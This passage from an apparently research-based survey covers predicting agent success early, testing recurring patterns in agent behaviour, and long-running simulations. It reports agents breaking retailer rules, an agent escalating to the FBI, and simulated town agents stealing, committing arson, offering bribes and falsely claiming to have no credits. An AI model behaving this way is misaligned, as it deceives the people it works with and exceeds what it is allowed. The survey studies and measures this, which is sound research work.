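where A_within comes from pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, A_cross comes from all other pairs, and w is the share of same-task pairs. In the example, w is 18%. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten runs each, it was 0.07%. If a monitor there went from guessing to perfection on the same-task pairs and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

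Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. The table shows their results for about 80,000 programming runs by three Llama-3 models. They always trained the predictor on some tasks and tested it on others.

| Information used | All runs together | Same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
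| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the model's failure rate on the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column rises with time. Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could have distorted the trend, but the rise also appeared in an analysis of only the runs that lasted at least ten turns. A stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, showed no such rise. Its same-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while its pooled score was about 0.67.

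They also retrained *EarlyEval* on the Qwen runs, again with separate tasks for training and testing. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had acted, which can only reflect the task. Its same-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run. This is consistent with the savings that Shi and colleagues report, because knowing which tasks usually fail is often enough to estimate a benchmark score.

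Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a same-task signal missing from visible behaviour was present inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models during the first ten turns, and the average same-task AUROC was 0.51 for both. For one of the models, they calculate that the test would probably have detected a score of 0.554 or more, so a weak early signal remains possible but a strong one is unlikely.

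Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to forecast for the more capable models. The same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model, so the figures for individual models are very uncertain.

### What agents report about their own chances

An operator can also ask the agent how confident it is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, did this at every step of long web searches. They tested five open models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The researchers also recorded the probability the models assigned to their own words, another common measure of uncertainty.

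At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no measure had a mean above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone. Agents were also overconfident, with a mean confidence of 77% at the halfway point, though only 31% of runs succeeded.

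An observer can't tell when a run is halfway through until it has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that testing a predictor at a set fraction of the run can therefore leak information about the run's length. One published predictor scored 0.63 when they tested it a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when they tested it after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Such a leak would tend to make early forecasts look better, so it can't explain Li and colleagues' low scores.

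The wording of the question is a more serious concern. In the main experiments, the agent had to say how likely its next action was to find useful information, and there is no strong reason to expect that estimate to predict early on whether its final answer will be right. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, on one model and two benchmarks. The scores again stayed low until near the end, which suggests that the wording is not the main cause of the low early scores.

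One proposed explanation for the weak early signal is path switching, in which an agent abandons one search direction for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then searched from the Nobel clue, and found the right man only when it combined the clues. The early confidence figures applied to a search the agent later abandoned, so they had little bearing on the answer.

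A search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found switches of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. For one model, the researchers also divided the questions into easy, medium and hard. Confidence predicted correctness better after the last switch in all three groups, so difficulty doesn't account for the whole change.

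This evidence is suggestive, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has usually gathered more evidence, and that alone could make its confidence more accurate. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, switches were rarer and halfway scores were higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, which fits the path-switching explanation. But agents switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam, in 37% of runs compared with 50% on TerminalBench, and their confidence still became informative only late. Path switching is probably part of the cause, but another difference between searching and command-line work must matter too.

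One possibility is that commands have lasting effects. Deleting a file limits what an agent can do next, while a fruitless web search changes nothing. The grocery agent's work is closer to command-line work in this respect, since an order of 400 cartons of milk on day 3 still affects the accounts on day 10.

### Comparing a run with earlier runs of the same task

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report much better forecasts in *Divergent Paths*, comparing only runs of the same task. They used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers; BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions; and AgentClinic, in which agents question and diagnose simulated patients. Three models attempted each task 50 times. The researchers kept only tasks with both successes and failures, so a predictor could not score well by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

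Their method converts every action and every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network, trained on other tasks, condenses the whole sequence into a single point. For a new task, the method needs a few finished runs with known results, typically four successes and four failures. It averages the points of each group and measures how far a new run lies from the two averages. If the distances are d_s for success and d_f for failure, the estimated chance of success is

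p = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f)).

A run at a distance of 1 from the successes and 3 from the failures gets an estimate of 88%.

For finished runs on τ²-Bench, the method's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the model, when it had about 33 earlier runs to compare with. A version trained for unfinished runs stopped a run when the estimated chance of success rose above 90% or fell below 10%. On τ²-Bench, it stopped 45% of runs, was right about 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% of runs, was right about 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps. If the stopped runs would otherwise have been of typical length, they ended a little past the halfway point on average.

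The 84% accuracy is too low for a well-calibrated predictor, which would be right on at least 90% of the runs it stops at that threshold. Accuracy also depends on how often runs of each task succeed. Some tasks in the test may have had as many as 45 successes in 50 runs, and a predictor that always forecast success on such a task would be right 90% of the time.

On AgentClinic, early forecasts were close to guesses at every threshold. To find out why, Gill and colleagues had the model regenerate the final message of each run, which contained the diagnosis, ten times. For the three models in the main experiment, only 40% to 61% of runs got the same grade all ten times. In the other runs, the result still depended on the random sampling of the final message, so no predictor could have predicted it with certainty from the conversation. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, 95% of runs got the same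 grade every time. The grocery agent's month is less likely to depend on a single message, but the shopkeeper could use the same test on any day she suspects is decisive.

### What explains the different results

The tasks account for some of the difference. The same method worked well on τ²-Bench and hardly at all on AgentClinic, and stated confidence was more informative in command-line tasks than in web searches. But early forecasts were poor for the programming runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, even though those runs also consisted of actions with lasting effects.

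Forecast accuracy also depends on the signal used. Li and colleagues had a second model read one agent's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this monitor scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. Both scores pool all questions, so the monitor's score may come partly from recognising hard questions.

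The largest difference is probably in what the predictor can compare a run with. The predictors in the programming study had never processed a run of the same task. Cancelling an order is right for one customer and wrong for another, so a general rule about cancellations is of little use. With four successes and four failures of the same task, a predictor can detect that the agent cancelled the order in the successful runs but not in the failed ones. As direct evidence, Gill and colleagues gave the same labelled examples to an untrained network with random weights, and it still scored 0.83 on finished τ²-Bench runs and 0.81 on BFCLv3. Training raised these scores to 0.92 and 0.88, but training on the wrong benchmarks lowered them to 0.82 or less.

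Timing also adds to the gap, because five turns into a long repair is much earlier in the run than halfway through a customer's request. Nobody has yet varied the task, the signal, the examples and the timing separately. Applying Gill and colleagues' method to the programming runs, at the same turns and with labelled runs of each task, would settle much of the question.

For the shopkeeper, this suggests keeping records of finished months. A monitor that can compare the current month with earlier good and bad months in the same shop has a better chance of predicting how the month will end than one trained on other shops.

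### When stopping a run is worthwhile

Even a fairly good forecast may not justify stopping a run. Suppose the shopkeeper tests an agent on simulated months, half of which succeed, and wants as many successes as possible for her money. A new run has a 50% chance of success at full price. Finishing a run that is already halfway through costs half as much, so it is worth doing unless the chance of success has fallen below about 25%. This threshold is lower when the warning comes later in the run.

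Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested such decisions by replaying recorded software-repair runs with a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, trying the tasks in turn solved 53. Choosing tasks with the help of another model's results solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy that used the true success rates. In a second set of replays, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns solved slightly fewer tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. They also simulated better monitors and estimated that early stopping would start to help at a same-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

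These thresholds apply to an operator who can move on to an easier task. The shopkeeper has only one shop to run, so a warning that leads her to check the orders herself could be useful at a much lower AUROC. Intervening can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor that forecast well lowered the success rate by interrupting runs that would have succeeded.

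In web research, Li and colleagues found that it was better to let the agent finish before deciding whether to restart it. One method restarted the agent if its final confidence was below 90%, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped during the search. Waiting works here because the agent can repeat a search from the beginning, whereas the grocery agent can't take back a month of orders.

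Early stopping can also save computation when developers train a model by trial and error. Gill and colleagues stopped runs early during training and used the forecast as the reward instead of the real result. A cautious setting saved 10% of the computation and left the model's success rate on new tasks at about 35%. A less cautious setting saved 47%, with a success rate of 32%. The difference between the two rates was within the variation between repeated trainings.

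### Longer runs and other kinds of conduct

These experiments were all much shorter than a run of days or weeks. Li and colleagues allowed at most 80 tool calls, far fewer than a run of *AutoVend* can take. Early forecasts should be less accurate for longer runs because the agent has more time to recover from a bad start. But false notes and wasted money can also accumulate over a longer run, which should make early forecasts more accurate. The published results don't show which effect is larger. The section on long-running simulations discusses whether simulated societies diverge early enough to be forecast.

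Long runs also make training data hard to collect, especially if failures are rare, because it may take dozens of runs to get four failures. A label for the whole month is also of little use on day 3. A warning window, such as "runs out of cash within the next three days", would give the predictor a nearer outcome to learn from, and a single month would supply many examples.

All of these predictors forecast whether the agent completes its task, but task completion can be a poor guide to how the agent behaves. Huang and colleagues checked 359 τ²-Bench runs in which agents handled a retailer's orders and returns against five written rules. One rule forbids changing an order whose status no longer permits it. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones, and confirmed each case in the original record. A predictor trained on task success would learn to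 rate those 21 runs as low risk.

To forecast misconduct, developers would have to label the misconduct itself. They can do this for a rule that agents break in one in twelve runs, but much rarer misconduct may not appear in the training data.

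## Testing for recurring patterns in agent behaviour

Every forecast in the previous section relied on a pattern in earlier runs, such as repeated rejected orders before a bad month. An evaluator who reads enough trajectories will find many such patterns, and some will be coincidences. A pattern counts as a regularity only if it recurs in new runs more often than a stated chance model predicts.

### From an impression to a test

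Suppose the shopkeeper reads ten month-long runs and suspects that the agent orders far too much milk whenever the shop has just run out. To test this, she has to state the pattern precisely enough for a program to count it, for example "an order of more than 60 cartons on the day after a stock-out". If she tries 50, 60 and 70 cartons and keeps the figure that gives the clearest result, she has tested three patterns.

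She also needs a chance model, which estimates how often large orders would follow stock-outs if the two were unconnected. One option is to shuffle the days within each run, so that every month keeps its stock-outs and large orders but in random order. If large orders follow 12 of 20 stock-outs in the real records and about 4 of 20 in the shuffled ones, coincidence is a poor explanation. A weekly rhythm could still mislead her, because the shop may run out every Saturday and place its main order every Sunday. She can allow for this by shuffling Sundays only with other Sundays, Mondays only with other Mondays, and so on.

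To compare two sets of instructions, she can leave the runs intact and swap their labels. If the instructions make no difference, any run could equally well have had either label. She computes the difference between the groups for every possible assignment of labels, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. When there are too many assignments to try them all, she draws B of them at random. If b of these match or exceed the real difference, then

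p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Testing for a longer sequence requires a chance model that preserves how often its shorter parts occur. Suppose a large order follows half of all stock-outs, and a price cut follows 40% of large orders. Then 20% of stock-outs would be followed by a large order and then a price cut, even if each step depended only on the one before. A simple Markov chain, which picks each step according to how often it followed the previous one in the data, reproduces that 20%. Only a clearly higher rate would be evidence of a longer routine.

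A researcher who notices a pattern in ten runs can't use those same runs to confirm it, because she picked the pattern for being frequent in them. She has to count it in runs she hasn't read yet.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Ten runs of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 steps, but steps from the same run resemble each other. They share a notebook, a cash balance and the effects of the same early decisions. If ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run, then R runs of m steps carry about as much information about an average as

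n_eff = R·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent steps. With ρ = 0.05, the 10,000 steps are worth 10,000/50.95 ≈ 196. An evaluator who treated them as independent would report a 50% rate with a margin of one percentage point, when the true margin is about seven.

Doubling the length of each run to 2,000 steps raises the effective sample size only from 196 to 198, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 393. Because steps within a run are correlated, shuffling or resampling individual steps gives misleadingly small p-values when comparing two agents. It is safer to compute one figure for each run and compare those.

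A small experiment can establish little when runs are the unit of analysis. With three runs under each of two sets of instructions, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if all three runs in one group score higher than all three in the other. With four runs per group, the minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014.

Testing many patterns makes false positives more likely. If the shopkeeper tests 20 patterns independently at the 5% level and none of them is real, her chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of patterns, which gives 0.0025 here. With five runs per group, no result can meet that threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/252 (about 0.004). With six, the smallest is 1/924 (about 0.001), which is low enough. Alternatively,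 she can search freely in half of her runs and test only the best candidate in the other half, where the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

### Self-conversations and spiritual themes

One of the best-known patterns in language model behaviour appeared when a model talked to itself. In May 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that, in over 90% of self-conversations, two copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, puts the share at nearly 100% and quotes an exchange that ends with "[Perfect stillness]".

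A pattern this frequent is hard to dismiss as chance, but the percentage depends on how broadly the reader defines a spiritual theme. It also applies to only one model and one kind of open-ended conversation. *Section 5*, a third party's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with earlier models. This is weak evidence that the pattern changes from one version to the next.

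Ko and Geiping cite two kinds of explanation. Scott Alexander proposed that each copy responds to its partner's positive tone with a slightly more positive one. If every message increased a small bias by 10%, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 messages. Other writers argue that without a human partner, a model drifts from its assistant persona towards whatever character its training reinforced most. Under the first explanation, different initial biases should lead to different endings, whereas under the second, many different openings could lead to the same ending. Ko and Geiping also cite work by Bricknell, who found several end states in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the conversations given as input. This finding fits the first explanation somewhat better, though it concerns a different model.

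### How to measure an attractor in a conversation

Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in debates on 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, with one side for and one against. Seven models debated both other models and copies of themselves, for 20 turns per debate. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns.

A separate program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers subtracted each topic's average from the messages on that topic, to remove the subject matter and leave the manner of discussion. They then compared where the debates ended. In the plots, each model's debates with itself moved to their own region. Debates without assigned sides showed the same separation, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

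The main score for this separation is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by W, the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre μ. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models exceed it. But for a model with endpoints a and a rival with endpoints b,

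mean‖a − b‖² = W + mean‖b − μ‖²,

so the score can never fall below 1, even for two identical models. After subtracting the automatic 1, the scores range from 0.50 to 3.08, and four of the eight are below 1. For those four, the rival's endpoints were on average closer to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints were.

A permutation test gives better evidence. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether endpoints lie closer to others with the same label than to the nearest other group. Grouped by model, the endpoints scored 0.066, and shuffling the labels 1,000 times gave p < 0.001. The models therefore end in different places, but the groups overlap heavily. Grouped by topic, the endpoints scored −0.032, but we can learn little from this because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of what would have made endpoints on the same topic similar.

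An attractor should also make conversations that start differently more alike by the end. From the first turn to the last, the spread between topics shrank by between 13% and 40% for three models and grew for the other five. Six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, presumably because that turn is the shared opening statement, which follows a fixed formula. Free discussion would naturally vary more than this opening. Even so, it is safer to conclude that different models end in different regions than that each model's conversations converge.

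### Which models pulled others

When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the final messages the same two models produced when each debated itself on the same topic. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping resampled whole topics to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95% interval lay above zero for 13 of the 17 pairings. Averaging each model's final messages over all topics before comparing them would have given 44% instead of 23.6%.

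To find out which model moved, they computed the pull of model B on model A,

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²,

where s_A and s_B are the endpoints of the two self-debates on a topic and m is A's endpoint when it debates B. A value of 0 means no movement towards B, and 1 means that A moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano debated only one other model, however, so its score may say as much about that partner.

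Random variation also inflates α. Suppose B has no influence at all and A's endpoint simply differs from run to run. If the self-debate happened to end unusually far from B, the next debate will probably end closer to B and look like a move in its direction. Let σ² be the average squared scatter of each model's endpoints around its centre for a topic, and D the distance between the two centres. The expected pull without any influence is then about

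σ² / (D² + 2σ²).

If D² is twice σ², this equals 0.25, which is close to Claude Haiku's measured average. Ko and Geiping don't report such a chance level for the pull. Subtracting one model's pull from the other's cancels part of the error, but only if both models vary equally.

Claude Haiku led all five of its partners on that difference, though its lead over Qwen 3.5 was indistinguishable from zero. Its largest lead, 0.54, was over Nemotron, but the two models' final messages were only 4% closer than in their self-debates, and the interval for that figure includes zero. The behavioural evidence for Haiku's influence is easier to interpret. A judge model found that Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and that its partners did so more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves.

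Ko and Geiping conclude that such conversations are partially predictable. Almost all endpoints had an α between 0 and 1, so one can roughly predict a debate's direction from the two models involved. But the endpoints were off the line between the two self-debates by an average of 82% of its length. When the researchers substituted self-debate endpoints from other topics, the figure was still 75%, so most of this scatter is ordinary variation between topics. Opinions were harder to predict than style. Some models softened their assigned position, GPT models arguing against a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok kept an extreme position throughout. These measures describe completed debates. A direct test of predictability would fit them on 19 topics and forecast the endpoint of the twentieth.

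### Transition matrices and stationarity

The endpoint of a run doesn't show how the agent moved between types of behaviour. A transition matrix does, by giving the probability of each next state for each current one. To estimate an entry, an evaluator counts the moves from one state to another and divides by the total number of moves from the first state. For example, if a shopkeeper classifies each day as steady trading or hoarding, one entry is the probability that a day of steady trading is followed by a day of hoarding.

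| Today | Steady tomorrow | Hoarding tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hoarding | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A stationary distribution is one that the matrix leaves unchanged. Here it is 75% steady and 25% hoarding, because switches from steady to hoarding are then as frequent as switches back (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). The influence of the first day is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 each day. After ten days, a shop that started out hoarding has a 74.5% chance of trading steadily, almost the same as any other shop.

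This forecast requires the same matrix to hold on day 3 and on day 25, but the matrix could change as the notebook fills with old entries. To check, the shopkeeper can estimate one matrix from the first half of each run and another from the second, and compare them. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, she swaps the two halves in a random selection of runs and repeats the comparison. She also has to check that the previous day's state doesn't improve the forecast once the current day's state is known. If hoarding always lasts until the storeroom is full, the forecast also depends on how long it has lasted, and two states are too few.

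You can't tell from a stationary distribution whether a process runs in a particular direction. Suppose the milk shelf cycles from full to low to empty and back to full, with a 40% chance each day of moving forward, a 10% chance of moving backward, and a 50% chance of staying the same. It then spends a third of the days in each state, but if the record were reversed, most changes would go backward through the cycle. Physicists measure this irreversibility by entropy production, the average logarithm of how many times likelier a sequence is than its reverse. For the milk shelf it is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4 ≈ 0.42 per day.

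*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) extends this measure to language models, which generate each token based on all the text so far. It attributes the irreversibility of longer passages to a mixture of cause and effect, mere order in time, and conventions such as a narrative arc.

### A proposed law of detailed balance

Some processes have no preferred direction. In detailed balance, moves between any two states f and g are equally frequent both ways,

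π(f) · P(g|f) = π(g) · P(f|g),

where π is the stationary distribution. With V = −ln π, this becomes

ln [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

V is called a potential and works like height on a landscape, with moves downhill more likely than moves uphill. The differences in height around any closed loop add up to zero, so the loop must be equally likely in both directions. The milk shelf fails this condition because a forward loop has probability 0.4³ and a backward one 0.1³, a ratio of 64.

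Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, reported that agents tend to satisfy detailed balance and called this the first macroscopic physical law of text generation by language models. In their simplest task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another such word. Each model generated 20,000 words. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five and usually ended at "ATTITUDE". A second agent, which used several models, searched for formulas to fit a dataset and made 50,228 moves between 7,484 formulas.

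The researchers fitted a potential by penalising uphill moves, then correlated differences in this potential with the logarithms of the measured ratios. For comparison, they redrew the destination of every move at random, and separately simulated moves that obeyed detailed balance exactly. They also had the model continue strings of random integers, as a control task without meaningful states.

| Task | Pairs with moves both ways | Random destinations | Measured correlation | Exact balance |
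|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words with sum 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digit sum 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words with sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Random integers, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random integers, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

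All five meaningful tasks are closer to exact balance than to random destinations, while both controls are closer to random destinations. This supports a tendency toward balance, as Song and colleagues describe it in their supplement, but not an exact law, because every measured value is below the value for exact balance. The last two Qwen word and number tasks add little evidence. With seven pairs, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.98 even if the pairs are independent, which includes the value for random destinations.

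Only loops can contradict detailed balance, because a potential can always fit pairs of states that form no loop. In Claude's results, every pair with moves both ways included "ATTITUDE", so the pairs formed no loop to test. For GPT-5 Nano and the formula search, the team checked 140 and 620 loops of three states and found them consistent with balance. But many of the moves in these loops were observed only a few times. If each of the six moves in a loop occurred only twice, the loop could favour one direction by a factor of about 30 and still lie within two standard errors of balance. The GPT-5 Nano control, which failed the loop test, had over three times as many observations per distinct move, so its violations were easier to detect.

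The result may also not extend to long-running agents. In the word task, the model received only the current word, not the earlier ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency may not hold when a state includes many tool calls and interactions with an outside environment. Running a grocery for a month consists mostly of such calls and interactions, and restocking is a cycle with a clear direction.

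### How training can produce a potential

Two members of the team later proposed a cause. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, consider training by reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If Q_ij is the original probability of moving from state i to state j, R_ij the reward for that move and β the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result is

T_ij = Q_ij · exp(R_ij/β) / Z_i,

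where Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the destination, so that R_ij = u_j, the ratio of moves both ways satisfies

ln(T_ij/T_ji) = ln(Q_ij/Q_ji) + (u_j/β + ln Z_j) − (u_i/β + ln Z_i).

Each bracket depends on only one state, so the brackets act as a potential. They grow as training goes on and β effectively falls, while the first term stays fixed.

Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on two small tasks: choosing the next of eight safety tests and choosing the next of 12 steps in checking a physics solution. They drew 4,096 samples from every state in every round. The correlation between the fitted potential and the measured ratios rose during training in both tasks. The formula also predicted the changes in individual probabilities from the original probabilities and the rewards, with one scale factor fitted per task. The correlations for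 these predictions were 0.76 and 0.89.

When rewards depended on the particular move, the model still earned more reward with training, but the final correlation fell from 0.78 to as low as 0.46. Training on the safety tests had almost no effect on the physics task. Another model, Gemma-4-E4B, began with a correlation of only 0.10 on the safety tests, although those states have a clear meaning. Detailed balance therefore looks more like a product of certain rewards than a general property of language models.

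Under this formula, the correlation can also rise without any change in the loop totals. The bracketed terms cancel around a closed loop, so ideal training leaves the loop's total unchanged. If the original model favoured one direction around the loop by a factor of 64, the trained model would too, and the correlation would rise only because the differences in potential had grown. A test on a long-running agent would need to report the loop totals as well as the correlation, with enough runs for the agent to make each move many times in both directions.

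## Long-running simulations

Testing for recurring patterns requires many long runs, which few operators have. Simulations can supply them because researchers can restart a simulated month with the same stock and cash. Published simulations range from one agent running a vending machine to towns of ten agents that trade, make laws and commit crimes. They offer direct evidence of what agents do over weeks, but most include too few repeated runs to show how often each outcome occurs.

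### One agent with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how widely runs of the same model can differ. The worst of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs ended at $476, while the other four averaged about $2,650. An evaluator who ran the model only once would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing the failed run, and might then have taken it as typical.

Runs usually derailed after an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. In some runs, the agent then spent many messages on matters that had little to do with selling drinks. The model received only a limited amount of its recent history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the history outgrew that limit and when the run failed. Running out of space therefore doesn't explain the timing of the failures, though an agent could still have failed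 to look up something it had saved.

The run that ended with an attempt to contact the FBI suggests another explanation. Once the agent had written that the business was closed, that statement was part of the input for every later decision, so the agent saw each new daily fee as a crime. The two Django runs in the first section diverged by the same mechanism, though the difference there began with a single word rather than a false belief.

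Newer agents derail less often. *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, and in *AutoVend* every run ended above its starting capital. But results still varied widely between runs. With three *AutoVend* runs per model and assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a model's true average is about ±27% for the steadiest models and ±114% for Kimi K3. A shopkeeper could expect such an agent to stay in business but could not predict its earnings with much precision.

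### Ten agents in a simulated town

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI ran five *Emergence World* towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Every town had the same map of more than 40 places, the same set of more than 120 tools and the same ten roles, such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. The towns differed only in their models. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Gemini and three Grok agents.

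An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its work to the others, who vote on grants. It can also ask for gifts or steal. At the town hall, agents can propose laws, which pass with 70% of the vote. They can remove an agent by the same procedure.

The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but other instructions encourage some of these acts. Agents must maintain their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The intelligence specialist's role description advises it to take what it can, and the conflict mediator's suggests physical confrontations. The researchers provided tools for theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. The crime rates therefore depend partly on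 how each model resolves conflicting instructions, and they don't indicate how often agents would commit crimes in a shop or an office.

The researchers defined eleven indicators to describe each town, and the table gives nine of them. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and arsons. Most of the crime totals come from a shorter account on the company's website, also by Akkil and colleagues.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
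|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 237 or 352 | 183 | 2 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 55–85% | about 55% | few proposals | no votes |
| Places visited by three or more agents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Tools used by three or more agents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
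| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| New tools made by agents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other two indicators measure relationships and the economy. Gemini's agents declared 48% of possible relationships with one another, and GPT-5-mini's declared 1%. Among the three towns with survivors, the mixed one had the most trade and the most unequal distribution of credits.

Crime rates did not predict whether agents survived. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's committed 683 in 15, which is about 46 a day in both towns, yet all of Grok's agents died and all of Gemini's survived. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes but died within seven days because they did not take the actions needed to survive.

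Several other indicators partly measure how long a town lasted. Agents that die on the fourth day can't publish 200 posts or amend a constitution many times, so the low figures for Grok and GPT-5-mini add little information beyond their early deaths. The eleven indicators therefore provide far fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence about each town.

The voting rule could account for part of the 98% approval rate in Claude's town, although Akkil and colleagues treat rates above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. A proposal passed automatically as soon as six agents besides its author had voted for it, and agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal (332 votes on 58 proposals). Voting may therefore often have ended before an opponent had voted, though an agent that wanted to object early could have done so.

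### Counting lies with an automatic classifier

Unlike punches, lies don't leave an unambiguous record, so Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 recorded actions. They then checked each suspected deception against the credit ledger and other records. The model raised 81 flags, all in four towns.

In Claude's town, the records confirmed 18 of 29 flagged deceptions. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would soon shut down when the ledger showed it still had some. The other 11 came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to test how others would react, and the researchers did not decide whether to count them. In the other three towns, 21 of 52 flags were confirmed as deceptions. Another 14 were not deceptions, often because an agent had truthfully accused someone of theft or arson, and nobody could check the remaining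 17.

The town with no crimes had the most confirmed lies, which an evaluator who tracked only crimes would have missed. But the ranking by lies is less certain than it looks, because one false claim sent to five agents counts five times. All 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes. The classifier also missed some cases because it read actions in batches of 50 and recorded a whole batch as harmless if the request failed.

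Offers of corruption were a poor predictor of actual corruption. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the records confirmed only two traded votes, one of which was refunded, and no completed bribes. A monitor that flagged every offer would have predicted far more corruption than took place.

### The same model among different neighbours

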